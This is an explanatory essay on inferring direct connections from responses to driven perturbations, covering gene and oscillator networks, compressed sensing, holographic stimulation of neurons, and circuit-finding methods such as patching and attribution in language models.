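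The data were very noisy, with an average error of 68% of the signal, so they allowed each gene only a few inputs and chose the combination that fitted best. The resulting map correctly showed the main relations, in which the gene *recA* activates *lexA* and *lexA* represses *recA*. They then used the map to calculate an unknown drive from the response to it. When they overproduced *recA* and *lexA* together, five of the nine genes changed significantly, but the calculation identified only the two they had driven. Mitomycin C, a drug that damages DNA, raised the activity of all nine. The calculation identified *recA*, the known target, and one other gene that was probably a false alarm, with p-values of 0.09 and 0.22. The drug result is weak evidence by itself, but together the two tests suggest that the method can separate direct from total effects in living cells.

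Gardner's method required a steady state and nearly linear behaviour around it. Genes also influence one another through proteins, which the experiment did not measure. The connections in the map are therefore direct only in that they pass through none of the other seven RNAs. Gardner and colleagues describe them as functional, not physical.

Timme (2007), in *Revealing Network Connectivity from Response Dynamics*, extended the idea to networks that never come to rest. The units are oscillators, and the phase of an oscillator is its position in its cycle. In a phase-locked network, all the oscillators run at one common frequency and the differences between their phases stay constant. A small constant drive speeds up or slows down the oscillators it reaches. The network then locks into a slightly different pattern at a slightly different frequency, so that

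Dᵢ = Ĵᵢ₁θ₁ + … + Ĵᵢₙθₙ.

Here θⱼ is the phase shift of oscillator j, and Dᵢ is the change in the common frequency minus the drive on oscillator i. The Ĵᵢⱼ depend on the connection strengths and on how steeply the coupling responds to a phase difference. Each experiment gives n equations for n² unknown strengths, so n independent experiments are enough.

Timme names two main requirements. The network's behaviour must be stable, and the effects of the connections must add together, at least for small changes. The drives must also be weak enough to keep the network phase-locked. Even then, if the experiments are too alike, small measurement errors can cause large errors in the inferred connections. Timme therefore discarded experiments whose responses nearly matched a combination of the others.

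Shandilya and Timme (2011), in *Inferring network topology from complex dynamics*, did away with the drive. They assume that each unit follows

dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + Jᵢ₁gᵢ₁(xᵢ, x₁) + … + Jᵢₙgᵢₙ(xᵢ, xₙ),

where fᵢ describes the unit on its own and gᵢⱼ the form of each coupling. If these functions are known, closely spaced recordings supply everything except the strengths Jᵢⱼ. One estimates the rate of change from successive states, calculates f and g, and solves for J. Each moment in time takes the place of an experiment. This worked almost perfectly in simulations of 32 oscillators, even when they were chaotic.

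This passive approach requires knowing f and g and recording all the units together, in order and at short intervals. The functions are hard to know for a living network, and Das and Fiete's results show that a map can be badly wrong when the assumed form is slightly off. The approach also fails if the units are perfectly synchronized and the coupling depends on the difference xⱼ − xᵢ, because that difference is then always zero and the recordings contain no information about the connections. Shandilya and Timme could recover the connections only from the period before the units had synchronized.

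Nitzan and colleagues went back to driving the network, so they no longer needed the known functions, the time order, the short intervals, or a steady state or regular rhythm. They still needed access to the network. In their 2014 review, Timme and Casadiego had judged that driving methods suited only simple, accessible systems, partly because researchers had to measure and drive every unit. That requirement remains a serious restriction for brains.

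### When the equations hold

The drive has to be small enough for the straight-line approximation but large enough to stand out from the noise. In the example with x², shifting both values by 1 instead of 0.1 raises the average of x² by 5, but the slope predicts 4. If the drive is too weak, the averages move by less than their sampling error. Nitzan and colleagues find that the strength doesn't need to be tuned precisely between these limits. Longer recordings and more experiments help against noise, though in Casadiego Bastidas's simulations the number of experiments needed rose roughly exponentially with the noise level. The upper limit also matters for language models, because ablating a component is usually a large change.

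The network must also be stationary, so that its averages describe a settled state. A network with several stable patterns of activity can be a problem because the drive may switch it from one to another. The difference in averages then mostly reflects the switch rather than the slopes around the old pattern.

The equations cannot determine what a unit acts on if its average barely shifts, because its column in Δz is then close to zero. This happens with two kinds of unit. A perfectly saturated unit is already at its limit, so extra input makes no difference. A unit that adapts quickly responds at first but soon returns to its old average. Slow adaptation is less of a problem, because the shift can still be measured if the experimenter finishes recording before the unit has adapted.

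The method estimates slopes at the undriven averages, so it can also miss a connection that changes with the network's state. In the earlier example dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂x₃, the slope with respect to x₂ is x₃. If x₃ swings evenly between positive and negative values, its average is zero. The estimated connection from unit 2 is then also zero, even though unit 2 acts on unit 1 almost all the time. Nitzan and colleagues expect correct results only for connections consistently present across the states the network visits.

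The experimenter must also know which units each drive reaches and how strongly. Mistakes about which units a drive reaches do more damage. Suppose the input to unit 1 of the chain leaks into unit 3 with a strength of 0.1. Unit 3 then moves by 0.35, as it would with a direct connection of 0.1, and an experimenter who doesn't know about the leak will infer that connection.

Not knowing the strength of the drives is less of a problem. As long as the drives in the first two experiments reach only units 1 and 2, the first two equations for unit 3 have zero on the right at any drive strength, so they still give J₃₁ = 0 and show that J₃₂ is half the size of unit 3's self-decay. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) relies on a similar assumption for gene-editing experiments, in which researchers know which gene they targeted but not how strongly they affected it.

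Unrecorded units can create false connections, depending on where they sit in the network. If nobody records unit 2 of the chain, the equations for unit 3 reduce to J₃₁ + 0.25J₃₃ = 0 and J₃₃ = −1. This gives J₃₁ = 0.25, so unit 1's total effect on unit 3 looks like a direct connection. A hidden unit that drives both 1 and 3 but receives nothing from the recorded units creates no false link, although it would in a correlational map. Its average is the same with and without the drive, so its influence cancels in the subtraction. In the simulations of Nitzan and colleagues, map quality declined gradually as the share of hidden units rose. It dropped only slightly when they recorded all the units but only one of the three variables that describe each.

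## How few experiments are enough, and has it worked on real neurons?

Solving the balance equations outright for a network of a thousand neurons would take at least a thousand experiments. But most neurons receive direct connections from only a small share of the others, so nearly all the unknown slopes are zero. Sparse recovery, also called compressed sensing, uses this fact to estimate the slopes from fewer experiments than there are unknowns.

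### Picking the solution with few connections

Suppose that three units, A, B and C, might feed a target unit. In one experiment, A and B each rise by 1 and the target's input rises by 2. In another, B and C each rise by 1 and the target's input again rises by 2. With a, b and c for the three connection strengths, this gives two equations for three unknowns:

a + b = 2

b + c = 2

Many solutions fit, including (2, 0, 2), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 0), but (0, 2, 0) is the only solution with a single connection. An experimenter who knows that the target has just one input can therefore conclude that the input comes from B.

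Checking every possible set of connections becomes impractical in a larger network. There are 230,300 ways to choose 4 inputs from 50 candidates, and about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 from 1,000. The usual shortcut is L1 minimization, which picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the example, this sum is 4 for (2, 0, 2), 3 for (1, 1, 1) and 2 for (0, 2, 0), so L1 minimization gives the right answer. Standard software can find the minimum quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

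Minimizing the sum of squares would give the wrong answer here. That sum is 4 for (0, 2, 0) but only about 2.67 for (0.67, 1.33, 0.67), a solution with three connections. Squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so spreading the strength over several units lowers the sum. With absolute values, spreading raises the sum, because lowering b by 0.1 means raising both a and c by 0.1. In an example from *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling* (Candès and Wakin, 2008), L1 minimization recovered a sparse signal exactly from 60 measurements, while minimizing squares with the same measurements gave a result that hardly resembled it.

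Real measurements contain noise, so the true connections never satisfy the equations exactly. A common remedy is the Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which allows some misfit. For the balance equations of unit i, it chooses the slopes that minimize

Σₘ [Iᵢ(m) + Jᵢ₁Δz₁(m) + … + JᵢₙΔzₙ(m)]² + λ(|Jᵢ₁| + … + |Jᵢₙ|).

The first part adds up the squared errors in the balance over all experiments. The second is the sum of absolute values again, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. If λ is zero, only the squared errors matter. As λ grows, more slopes become exactly zero.

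The Lasso also shrinks the estimated strengths of the connections it keeps. Suppose there is one candidate, its change is 1 in a single experiment, and λ is 0.2. If a strength of 1 fits the data best, the Lasso returns 0.9. If 0.05 fits best, it returns 0. The Lasso would therefore remove any real connection weaker than 0.1, but also many false ones caused by noise.

### How many measurements it takes

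Suppose only one of 1,024 candidates connects to the target. An experimenter could find it in ten experiments by driving half the candidates at once, seeing whether the target responds, and then repeating the test on whichever half contains the connection. Sparse recovery also needs few experiments, but the experimenter can pick all the groups at random in advance, instead of basing each one on the last result, and work out the answer afterwards.

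A number of measurements proportional to k log(N/k) can be enough to find k connections among N candidates. With natural logarithms, this expression is about 46 for 10 connections among 1,000 candidates and about 69 for 10 among 10,000, so ten times as many candidates require only about 50% more measurements.

The constant of proportionality depends on the kind of measurement. Candès and Wakin mention a practical rule of about four measurements per nonzero entry. In their example, they simplified a megapixel image to 25,000 nonzero coefficients, then recovered the simplified image exactly from 96,000 measurements. Guaranteeing that only one solution has k or fewer connections requires at least 2k measurements, because two such solutions can differ in up to 2k entries.

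These counts assume that the candidates do not change in step, as units 2 and 3 of the earlier three-unit chain do if nobody drives unit 3. Researchers measure this problem by the coherence of the measurement matrix, the table with a row for each experiment and a column for each candidate:

μ = the largest value of |u · v| / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) over all pairs of columns u and v.

The product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of column u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A coherence of 1 means that two candidates always change in the same proportion, and a coherence of 0 means that u · v is 0 for every pair of columns. Driving all three units of the chain in turn gives a coherence of 0.49, while leaving out the third experiment raises it to 1.

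The lower the coherence, the fewer measurements L1 minimization needs. Tables of random numbers usually have low coherence, so engineers who can design their measurements freely often choose them at random.

### When the network determines the measurements

An experimenter who drives a network has less freedom, because they can choose the drives but can't directly choose the measurement matrix, which is Δz, the table of the network's responses. Strongly connected units tend to respond alike, whatever the drives. Coherence is essentially a correlation between units across experiments, so the correlations that cause errors in passive maps also make sparse recovery harder.

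The review *Data Based Identification and Prediction of Nonlinear and Complex Dynamical Systems* (2017) reports that in sparse networks of oscillators, far fewer drives than units can be enough to infer the connections if the drives are sufficiently independent of each other. But Hayden, Chang and colleagues (2014) show in *Compressed Sensing for Network Reconstruction* that independent drives are not always enough in linear networks.

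Their example is a ring of six units in which each feeds the next. The experimenter drives units 1, 2 and 3, one per experiment. Units 4, 5 and 6 are not driven, so they always change in proportion to unit 3. The data fit the true ring no better than a map in which unit 3 feeds units 4, 5, 6 and 1 directly. Every unit has exactly one input in both maps, so assuming sparsity does not help to choose between them. Only the inputs to units 2 and 3 are certain. With one driven unit per experiment, a ring of any size needs as many experiments as it has units.

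Driving several units at once solves the problem. For the same ring, three experiments can be enough if each drives the right three units, but the experimenter would have to know the ring to pick them. Hayden and colleagues therefore simulated random networks of 20 units, with at most two inputs per unit, and compared ways of choosing the drives without that knowledge. With one driven unit per experiment, all 20 experiments were necessary despite the sparsity. With enough driven units per experiment, the sparse solution was unique after five experiments, or 2k + 1, where k is the maximum number of inputs per unit and the extra experiment accounts for the unknown strength of the drive. With fewer driven units, favouring those that had been driven least worked better than choosing at random. The best strategy was to look for sets of units that were still indistinguishable in the data and drive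 one of those.

Even when the sparse solution is unique, L1 minimization may not find it. In the simulations, finding the solution this way took more experiments than were needed to make it unique. Coherence also rose with connection strength, and for some networks it seems to stay above a certain level no matter how many measurements are added.

Chang, Gray and Tomlin (2014) write in *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* that the low-coherence condition typically fails in gene networks, so L1 methods can produce fairly good maps but cannot guarantee correct ones. Data are also scarce. In a breast cancer pathway they studied, each data set had 8 time points for 20 proteins, with 400 possible connections. By the four-to-one rule, eight measurements would support only about two inputs per protein even if coherence were low.

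A researcher can at least calculate coherence without knowing the true map, since it depends only on the measurements. Chang and colleagues use it to plan the next experiment. If the activity of two genes is too similar to tell apart, the researcher can inhibit or stimulate one of them and measure again.

### Tests on simulated networks

Recovery can succeed even when the guarantee does not hold, so simulations with known connections are a better guide. Nitzan and colleagues mainly simulated networks of 50 Goodwin oscillators, a simple model of biological rhythms such as the daily clock in cells. Each oscillator had four randomly chosen inputs. As standard, they ran 25 experiments, half the number of oscillators, and recorded 100 states in each. If we treat each oscillator as a single unit that also affects itself, each row of the Jacobian has five nonzero slopes, so by the four-to-one rule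 about 20 experiments should be enough.

L1 minimization estimates a strength for every possible connection. Nitzan and colleagues ranked these estimates by size and scored the ranking by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real connection ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC rose with the number of experiments and approached 1 as the noise fell to zero. The number of experiments needed for an AUC above 0.95 grew more slowly than the size of the network, as the theory predicts, and sparser networks needed fewer. The number needed changed only weakly with noise over the range tested, whereas Casadiego Bastidas found that it rose much more steeply. Ranking positive and negative slopes separately, to distinguish activating from inhibiting connections, improved the score further.

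The method also worked in simulations of chaotic oscillators, gene regulators close to a steady state, and the fruit fly's daily clock. It outperformed correlation, partial correlation, mutual information (a general measure of statistical dependence) and transfer entropy, which measures how much one unit's past improves a prediction of another unit based on that second unit's own past. The comparison favours the driving method because the other measures don't use the known drives, although gaining that extra information is the reason for driving a network.

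Even with an AUC of 0.95, an inferred map can contain many false connections when real ones are rare. These networks have 200 real connections and 2,250 absent ones between different oscillators. With an AUC of about 0.96, a threshold that finds 180 of the real connections could also include 225 false ones, so more than half of the connections in the map would be false. A high AUC shows that the strongest candidates are worth following up, but not that the whole map is reliable.

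Sparse recovery seems to need even fewer experiments when the experimenter controls the measurement matrix. In *The Role of Sparsity in Inverse Problems for Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics*, Barranca, Kovačič and Zhou (2019) simulated 1,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their input until they reach a threshold, then fire and reset. Each neuron received about 10 of 10,000 external inputs. The task was to find which inputs reached which neuron, so the measurement matrix was the list of inputs, and using random inputs gave it low coherence.

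With 1,000 random input patterns, the error in the recovered connections was 13% of the size of the true ones, with both measured as the root of the summed squares. Most of the improvement came within the first 250 patterns. That is a fortieth of the number of candidates, but about six times the number given by the four-to-one rule for 10 connections. In a smaller network, the number of patterns needed rose at an increasing rate as the connections became denser.

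### Driving groups of real neurons

Experimenters can find the inputs to a real neuron by recording from it with an electrode while making other neurons fire. They first give the candidate neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, a technique called optogenetics. They then use holography to split a laser beam into spots that each hit one chosen neuron. *Multiphoton Neurophotonics* points out that testing candidates one by one is inefficient because most are not connected to the recorded neuron, so they evoke no response. Stimulating neurons in groups tests many candidates at once.

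Timing makes this problem easier than the one Nitzan and colleagues address. A direct connection produces a current within milliseconds, before much of the signal can travel through other neurons, so the experimenter can separate direct from indirect effects without recording every neuron in between. The measurement matrix only has to list which candidates fired in each trial, and the experimenter can randomize which ones the laser hits. But a neuron that the laser hits does not always fire, and one that fires does not always pass on its signal.

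*Compressive sensing of functional connectivity maps from patterned optogenetic stimulation* (Navarro and Oweiss, 2023) tested group stimulation in simulated networks. With reliable signals and a connection probability of 10%, stimulating groups found over 90% of the connections in half the trials that one-by-one stimulation needed. This advantage disappeared once the probability rose above about 16%, and the share of connections found fell dramatically as signals became less reliable. The study used the same λ for all networks, which let through too many false connections in the sparsest ones, where the connection probability was 2%.

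*Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation* (Triplett, Gajowa and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach in slices of mouse visual cortex. In the main experiments, the candidates were parvalbumin (PV) neurons, which inhibit other cells, and the recorded cell was a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex. The researchers stimulated random groups of ten neurons 30 times a second. Each laser pulse lasted 3 to 5 milliseconds and almost always caused either one spike or none.

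When pulses come that fast, one response has not ended when the next begins, so the researchers trained an artificial neural network on 50,000 simulated recordings to isolate the current that followed each pulse and remove electrical noise. They then used a second program to infer the connections.

### Why the standard algorithm did poorly

For comparison, Triplett and colleagues also ran CoSaMP, a standard algorithm for sparse recovery, in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, 10% of which had connections. Even though they gave it the true number of connections, its accuracy (R²) was below 0.6 after 30 seconds of stimulation and never reached 0.95. An R² of 1 means the estimated connection strengths equal the true ones, and an R² of 0 means they are no more accurate than using the average true strength for every candidate.

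The algorithm's measurement matrix lists the neurons that the laser hit, not those that fired. Suppose a neuron causes a current of 100 whenever it fires, but fires in only half the trials. CoSaMP fits one fixed strength of about 50. When the neuron does fire, the remaining 50 is unexplained, and the algorithm may attribute it to other neurons in the group. Spontaneous currents also make it harder to attribute current to the right neurons.

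Triplett and colleagues instead treat the spikes as unknowns. Their algorithm, CAVIaR, models the total current in trial m as

y(m) = w₁s₁(m) + w₂s₂(m) + … + w_N s_N(m) + noise,

where w is the strength of a connection and s is 1 if that neuron fired and passed on its signal, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm estimates the strengths from its current guess about the spikes, then uses these strengths to improve the guess, and repeats.

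CAVIaR also removes false connections by using the fact that a stronger laser makes a neuron more likely to fire. Triplett and colleagues varied the laser power at random between at least three levels. If a candidate's apparent spikes do not become more common as power increases, they are probably spontaneous currents that happened to coincide with the pulses, so CAVIaR sets the connection to zero. It does the same if the candidate seems to fire too rarely at full power, after allowing for the rate of spontaneous currents. The zeros in the map come mainly from these checks rather than from an L1 penalty.

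An earlier algorithm that also modelled spikes but lacked these checks got worse with more data, because it kept accumulating false connections. CAVIaR reached an R² of 0.98 in the simulation, and still reached 0.88 when spontaneous currents were 20 times as frequent.

### How well the maps agreed

No one knows the true connections in a slice, so Triplett and colleagues compared the group-based map with one from one-by-one stimulation of the same neurons. They mixed the two kinds of trial at random and analysed them separately. Precision is the share of connections in the group-based map that also appear in the one-by-one map, and recall is the share of connections in the one-by-one map that also appear in the group-based map. The last column compares the estimated connection strengths. SST (somatostatin) neurons are another type of inhibitory neuron.

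| Connection | Experiments | Average candidates per experiment | Precision | Recall | R² of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV to pyramidal | 14 | 187 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SST to pyramidal | 9 | 120 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Pyramidal to PV | 6 | 588 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Pyramidal to pyramidal | 10 | 472 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

The two methods agreed closely in the PV experiments, which covered 2,619 candidates. In one slice, both picked out the same 7 neurons from 169. They agreed less for the other cell types. In the pyramidal-to-pyramidal experiments, the recorded neuron was usually light-sensitive itself, so the laser could produce a current in it directly. PV neurons have faster and more irregular currents, which may explain the low recall when Triplett and colleagues recorded from them.

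These scores measure whether the two maps agree, not whether they are correct. Both maps went through the same two programs, so an error that CAVIaR makes in both kinds of trial would not lower the scores. Triplett and colleagues also excluded recordings with at most one connection, reasoning that the candidates probably had too little of the light-sensitive protein. That is reasonable, but it removes recordings where a false connection would have been especially noticeable.

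Triplett and colleagues partly addressed this concern by placing a second electrode on a candidate neuron in four cases and recording its spikes directly. The group-based map included all four connections, and CAVIaR inferred the spikes about as well from group trials as from one-by-one trials. With only four pairs, however, they could have missed a moderate difference.

### Predicting groups the model had not seen

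In the most informative test, which did not rely on the one-by-one map, Triplett and colleagues left out all trials with one group of neurons, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the average response to the missing group at three laser powers. They repeated this for every group. Across the 14 PV experiments, the mean R² between predicted and measured responses was 0.71. CoSaMP and the earlier spike-based algorithm did worse in every experiment.

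This also tests whether the effects of the neurons add up. PV neurons inhibit one another, so stimulating ten together might have kept some of them from firing. If it had, the responses to groups would have been systematically smaller than predicted, but they were not. The test would have revealed missed connections if they were strong and reliable, because some groups would have produced a large current where the model predicted none. It is less sensitive to weak connections, which contribute little to the total. Since every neuron in a missing group also appeared in other groups, the test covers only new combinations of neurons, not new neurons.

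### What groups save in practice

The group-based maps also took much less time. In the PV experiments, they reached an R² of 0.9 with their final versions after less than 200 milliseconds of stimulation per candidate. One-by-one stimulation took 800 milliseconds with the same programs and 1.1 seconds with the earlier algorithm. For 187 candidates, the group-based maps would need less than 40 seconds, compared with almost three and a half minutes for one-by-one stimulation with the earlier algorithm. The comparison measures how fast each method's estimates settle toward its own final map, not how fast they become correct.

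The gain was larger in the simulation with 1,000 candidates, where groups of 20 at 50 pulses a second took 30 seconds to reach an R² of 0.95. One-by-one stimulation at the customary 10 pulses a second took more than 30 minutes with the earlier algorithm. The faster pulses and better analysis account for part of this difference. But the experiments in slices probably understate what groups can do, because Triplett and colleagues repeated each group several times to allow the prediction test. Their simulations show that using a new group in every trial is more efficient.

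Even so, none of these tests used fewer trials than candidates. Thirty seconds at 50 pulses a second is 1,500 trials for 1,000 candidates. In the slices, 200 milliseconds per candidate at 30 pulses a second is six trials each, or about 1,000 for the 169 candidates in the example above. With seven connections, the four-to-one rule would have suggested 28 trials. Much of the gap is due to neurons that fail to fire, spontaneous currents and noise, which experimenters must average out over many trials. Stimulating candidates in groups helps because each trial then provides information about ten or twenty of them instead of one. So far, sparse recovery has mainly helped experimenters collect repeated measurements from real neurons faster.

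Connections are harder to map in living brains than in slices because living brains have more spontaneous activity and more indirect signals. Triplett and colleagues say their method still needs validation in living brains. Chen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *High-throughput in vivo synaptic connectivity mapping of neuronal micro-circuits*, combined holographic stimulation with compressed sensing in living animals. But an electrode reveals the inputs to only one neuron, or one row of the Jacobian, so a complete map of a few hundred neurons would require recording from each in turn. The Institut de la Vision, where part of that team works, is trying to replace the electrodes with fluorescent indicators, so that light could both stimulate the neurons and record their responses.

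## If a model's weights are known, what is left to recover?

Experimenters drive a living network to estimate its Jacobian because they do not know the functions that govern it. In an artificial network, the weights define those functions, so a computer can calculate the slopes exactly. It usually does this by backpropagation, which starts from one target and works backwards, applying the chain rule of calculus at each step. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass give the target's slope with respect to every earlier unit, without sampling noise. Driving the network would take many runs to estimate the same slopes less accurately.

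Suppose that a target has 1,000 candidate sources, of which about ten matter:

| Method | Passes through the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | All 1,000 slopes |
| Sparse recovery | About 40 to 50 forward | Estimates of the ten, if the others are close to zero and the sources do not change in step |
| Changing one source at a time | About 1,000 forward | The effect of each change at full size |

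A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so backpropagation requires about as much as three forward passes. Sparse recovery takes more than ten times as much computation as backpropagation.

The comparison is closer when there are many targets, because each backward pass covers one target while a driven run can record every unit. For 1,000 targets, backpropagation needs 1,000 backward passes, but the same 50 driven runs could in principle serve all of them. This would require each target to have only a few sources that matter, and in a transformer almost no slope is exactly zero.

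Ordinary backpropagation gives total effects. In the earlier example, where B = 2A and C = 3B − 6A, the slope of C with respect to A is zero. Telling the software to treat B as a constant gives the direct effect, a slope of −6, without solving a system of equations.

Calculating every direct connection and how steep it is on a given input therefore takes little compute. But as Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn, not what they learn. Researchers still have to find out which of the many connections matter for a behaviour, and they already have several ways to do so.

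### Multiplying weights

The simplest way to calculate a direct connection from known weights uses no input text. Suppose an earlier component adds (1, 0, 2) to the residual stream for each unit of its activation, and a later unit has input weights (3, 1, −1). The virtual weight between them is 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, so an activation of 4 in the earlier component adds 4 to the later unit's input.

This covers only the direct route through the residual stream, not routes through other components. MLP blocks are a particular problem. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a meaningful direction in an MLP block usually combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. As a result, no single product of weights describes a route through all of them.

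Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic avoided this problem in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing the MLP blocks with a trained substitute whose units are features. Most of the weights between features were still hard to interpret. They became easier to interpret when the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Features for sums ending in 5, for example, received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Even with exact weights, the researchers needed data on what the model does with real inputs to find the connections worth examining.

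### Patching paths and edges

Path patching measures the effect of a realistic, full-size change along a chosen route. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending it to any number of routes. Everything off the route keeps its original value, so path patching can miss a connection that matters only when something else changes too. For example, if either of two heads can produce the right answer alone, patching them one at a time has no effect.

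ACDC, the algorithm from Conmy and colleagues that deletes edges one at a time, partly avoids this because it does not restore an edge it has deleted. Let D(H) be the difference between the predictions of the full model and those of the pruned model H. The algorithm deletes an edge if

D(H without the edge) − D(H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. With the two interchangeable heads, it would delete the edge from whichever head it tests first and then keep the other, because by then the model depends on it. The result looks as if only one head were involved. Conmy and colleagues did find a case where the order of testing changed the circuit. They also report that the algorithm is very sensitive to the threshold and to the measure of performance, and that it tends to miss heads that work against the right answer.

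Each test takes a forward pass, so testing every edge is slow. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead uses gradient descent to adjust a mask over all the edges at once, searching for a small set to keep. In CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times the size of those usually studied this way, it found circuits that used 0.04% of the edges and matched the full model's performance on a task. The goal resembles that of sparse recovery, but the method depends on gradients.

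### Estimating patching effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of tests with one calculation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the normal input and once on an altered one. They then score the edge from component u to component v as

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL.

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the two inputs, and ∇ᵥL is the slope of the loss L with respect to the input of v. A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so replacing zᵤ with z′ᵤ on this edge changes the input of v by exactly z′ᵤ − zᵤ. The score estimates how this change would affect the model's final prediction rather than how steeply v responds to u, so a single backward pass is enough for all the edges.

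These estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes descriptions of computer code, the scores matched the measured effects of patching only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. Yet EAP recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Picking the right edges requires only a roughly correct ranking. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone.

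A local slope can also be zero when the true effect is large. Suppose a unit's output is zero until its input x exceeds 1, and x − 1 after that. If x is 0 on the normal input and 3 on the altered one, patching raises the output by 2, but the slope at x = 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. The estimate is also zero if one measures performance by how far the predictions have moved from the normal ones. That distance is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so every slope there is zero.

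*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses this with EAP-IG (integrated gradients), which averages the slope over several inputs between the altered one and the normal one. With five steps in the example, the slopes at x = 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0 are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average of 0.6 gives an estimated effect of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, close to the true 2.

In a real model, EAP-IG blends the two input texts, so it changes every component at once. Patching changes only one edge, so EAP-IG would not reproduce patching's effect exactly even with an unlimited number of steps. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects of patching. This was higher than EAP's correlation in every task, but EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's. When Hanna and colleagues scored edges on the Mary and John task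 by the gap between the two names, circuits from either gradient method levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 80%.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues make the edges exact by simplifying the model, one prompt at a time. They replace each MLP block with the trained features, add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns and the rescaling at the values they had on that prompt. What remains between the features is linear, so an edge is simply

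(activation of the source) × (weight from source to target),

and the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. To find the nodes that matter most, they add up routes of every length with the series A + A² + A³ + …, where A contains the sizes of the direct effects, scaled so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. This is the series that relates direct to total effects in driven networks, but here the direct effects are known from the start.

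Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph does not explain why a head attends where it does. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Researchers can investigate that step with path patching, by sending a change only into the inputs that determine a head's attention. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, though a feature suppressed by another may be part of the explanation.

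The edges are exact only for the simplified model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. Agreement was much worse many layers after the suppressed features.

### Large changes

A method that infers connections from responses would still be useful if it revealed something that methods using the weights miss, or if it required less computation. For example, it might reveal the effects of large changes such as ablations, which a slope at one point can predict poorly.

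Some of these errors have simple fixes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common reasons why gradients miss important components. One is that attention weights barely respond to small changes when they are close to 0 or 1. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using gradients only after that step, corrects most of this problem and takes less compute than two forward passes.

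The other problem is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 on the output and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass, removing one layer's contribution each time, so that the two effects do not cancel in every estimate.

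Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network curves in response to a change, rather than to the component itself. Their correction adds the curvature along the direction of the change. In the earlier example with x², the slope predicted a change of 4 instead of 5, and the curvature term adds the missing 1. For large changes, they split the path into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

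| Model and task | Slope only | Curvature correction, five steps | Slopes averaged over ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.8 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 56.9 | too costly |

So gradients can often capture the effects of large changes, as long as one calculates them at more than one point. Zhang and Wang also calculate a score that flags unreliable estimates. In GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

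The factual tasks are an exception. In a smooth network, adding up the slopes along the whole path gives the exact effect, so the error of both corrections should approach zero as the number of steps grows. In Gemma-2-2B, the two corrections agree closely with each other but are still about 41% off. Either the network changes too abruptly for five or ten steps to capture, or something other than curvature separates these estimates from the measured effects. In such cases patching is still safer, and for a short list of components it takes a manageable amount of compute.

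### Averages over many inputs

Researchers usually want to know what a component does across many inputs, and patching every component on each input multiplies the number of runs. A response-based method could use a different input in every run and let the variation between inputs average out. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple version called subsampling. They patched a random subset of components in each run, then compared the average effect of subsets that included a given component with the average effect of subsets that did not. Like group stimulation of neurons, subsampling assumes that effects roughly add up.

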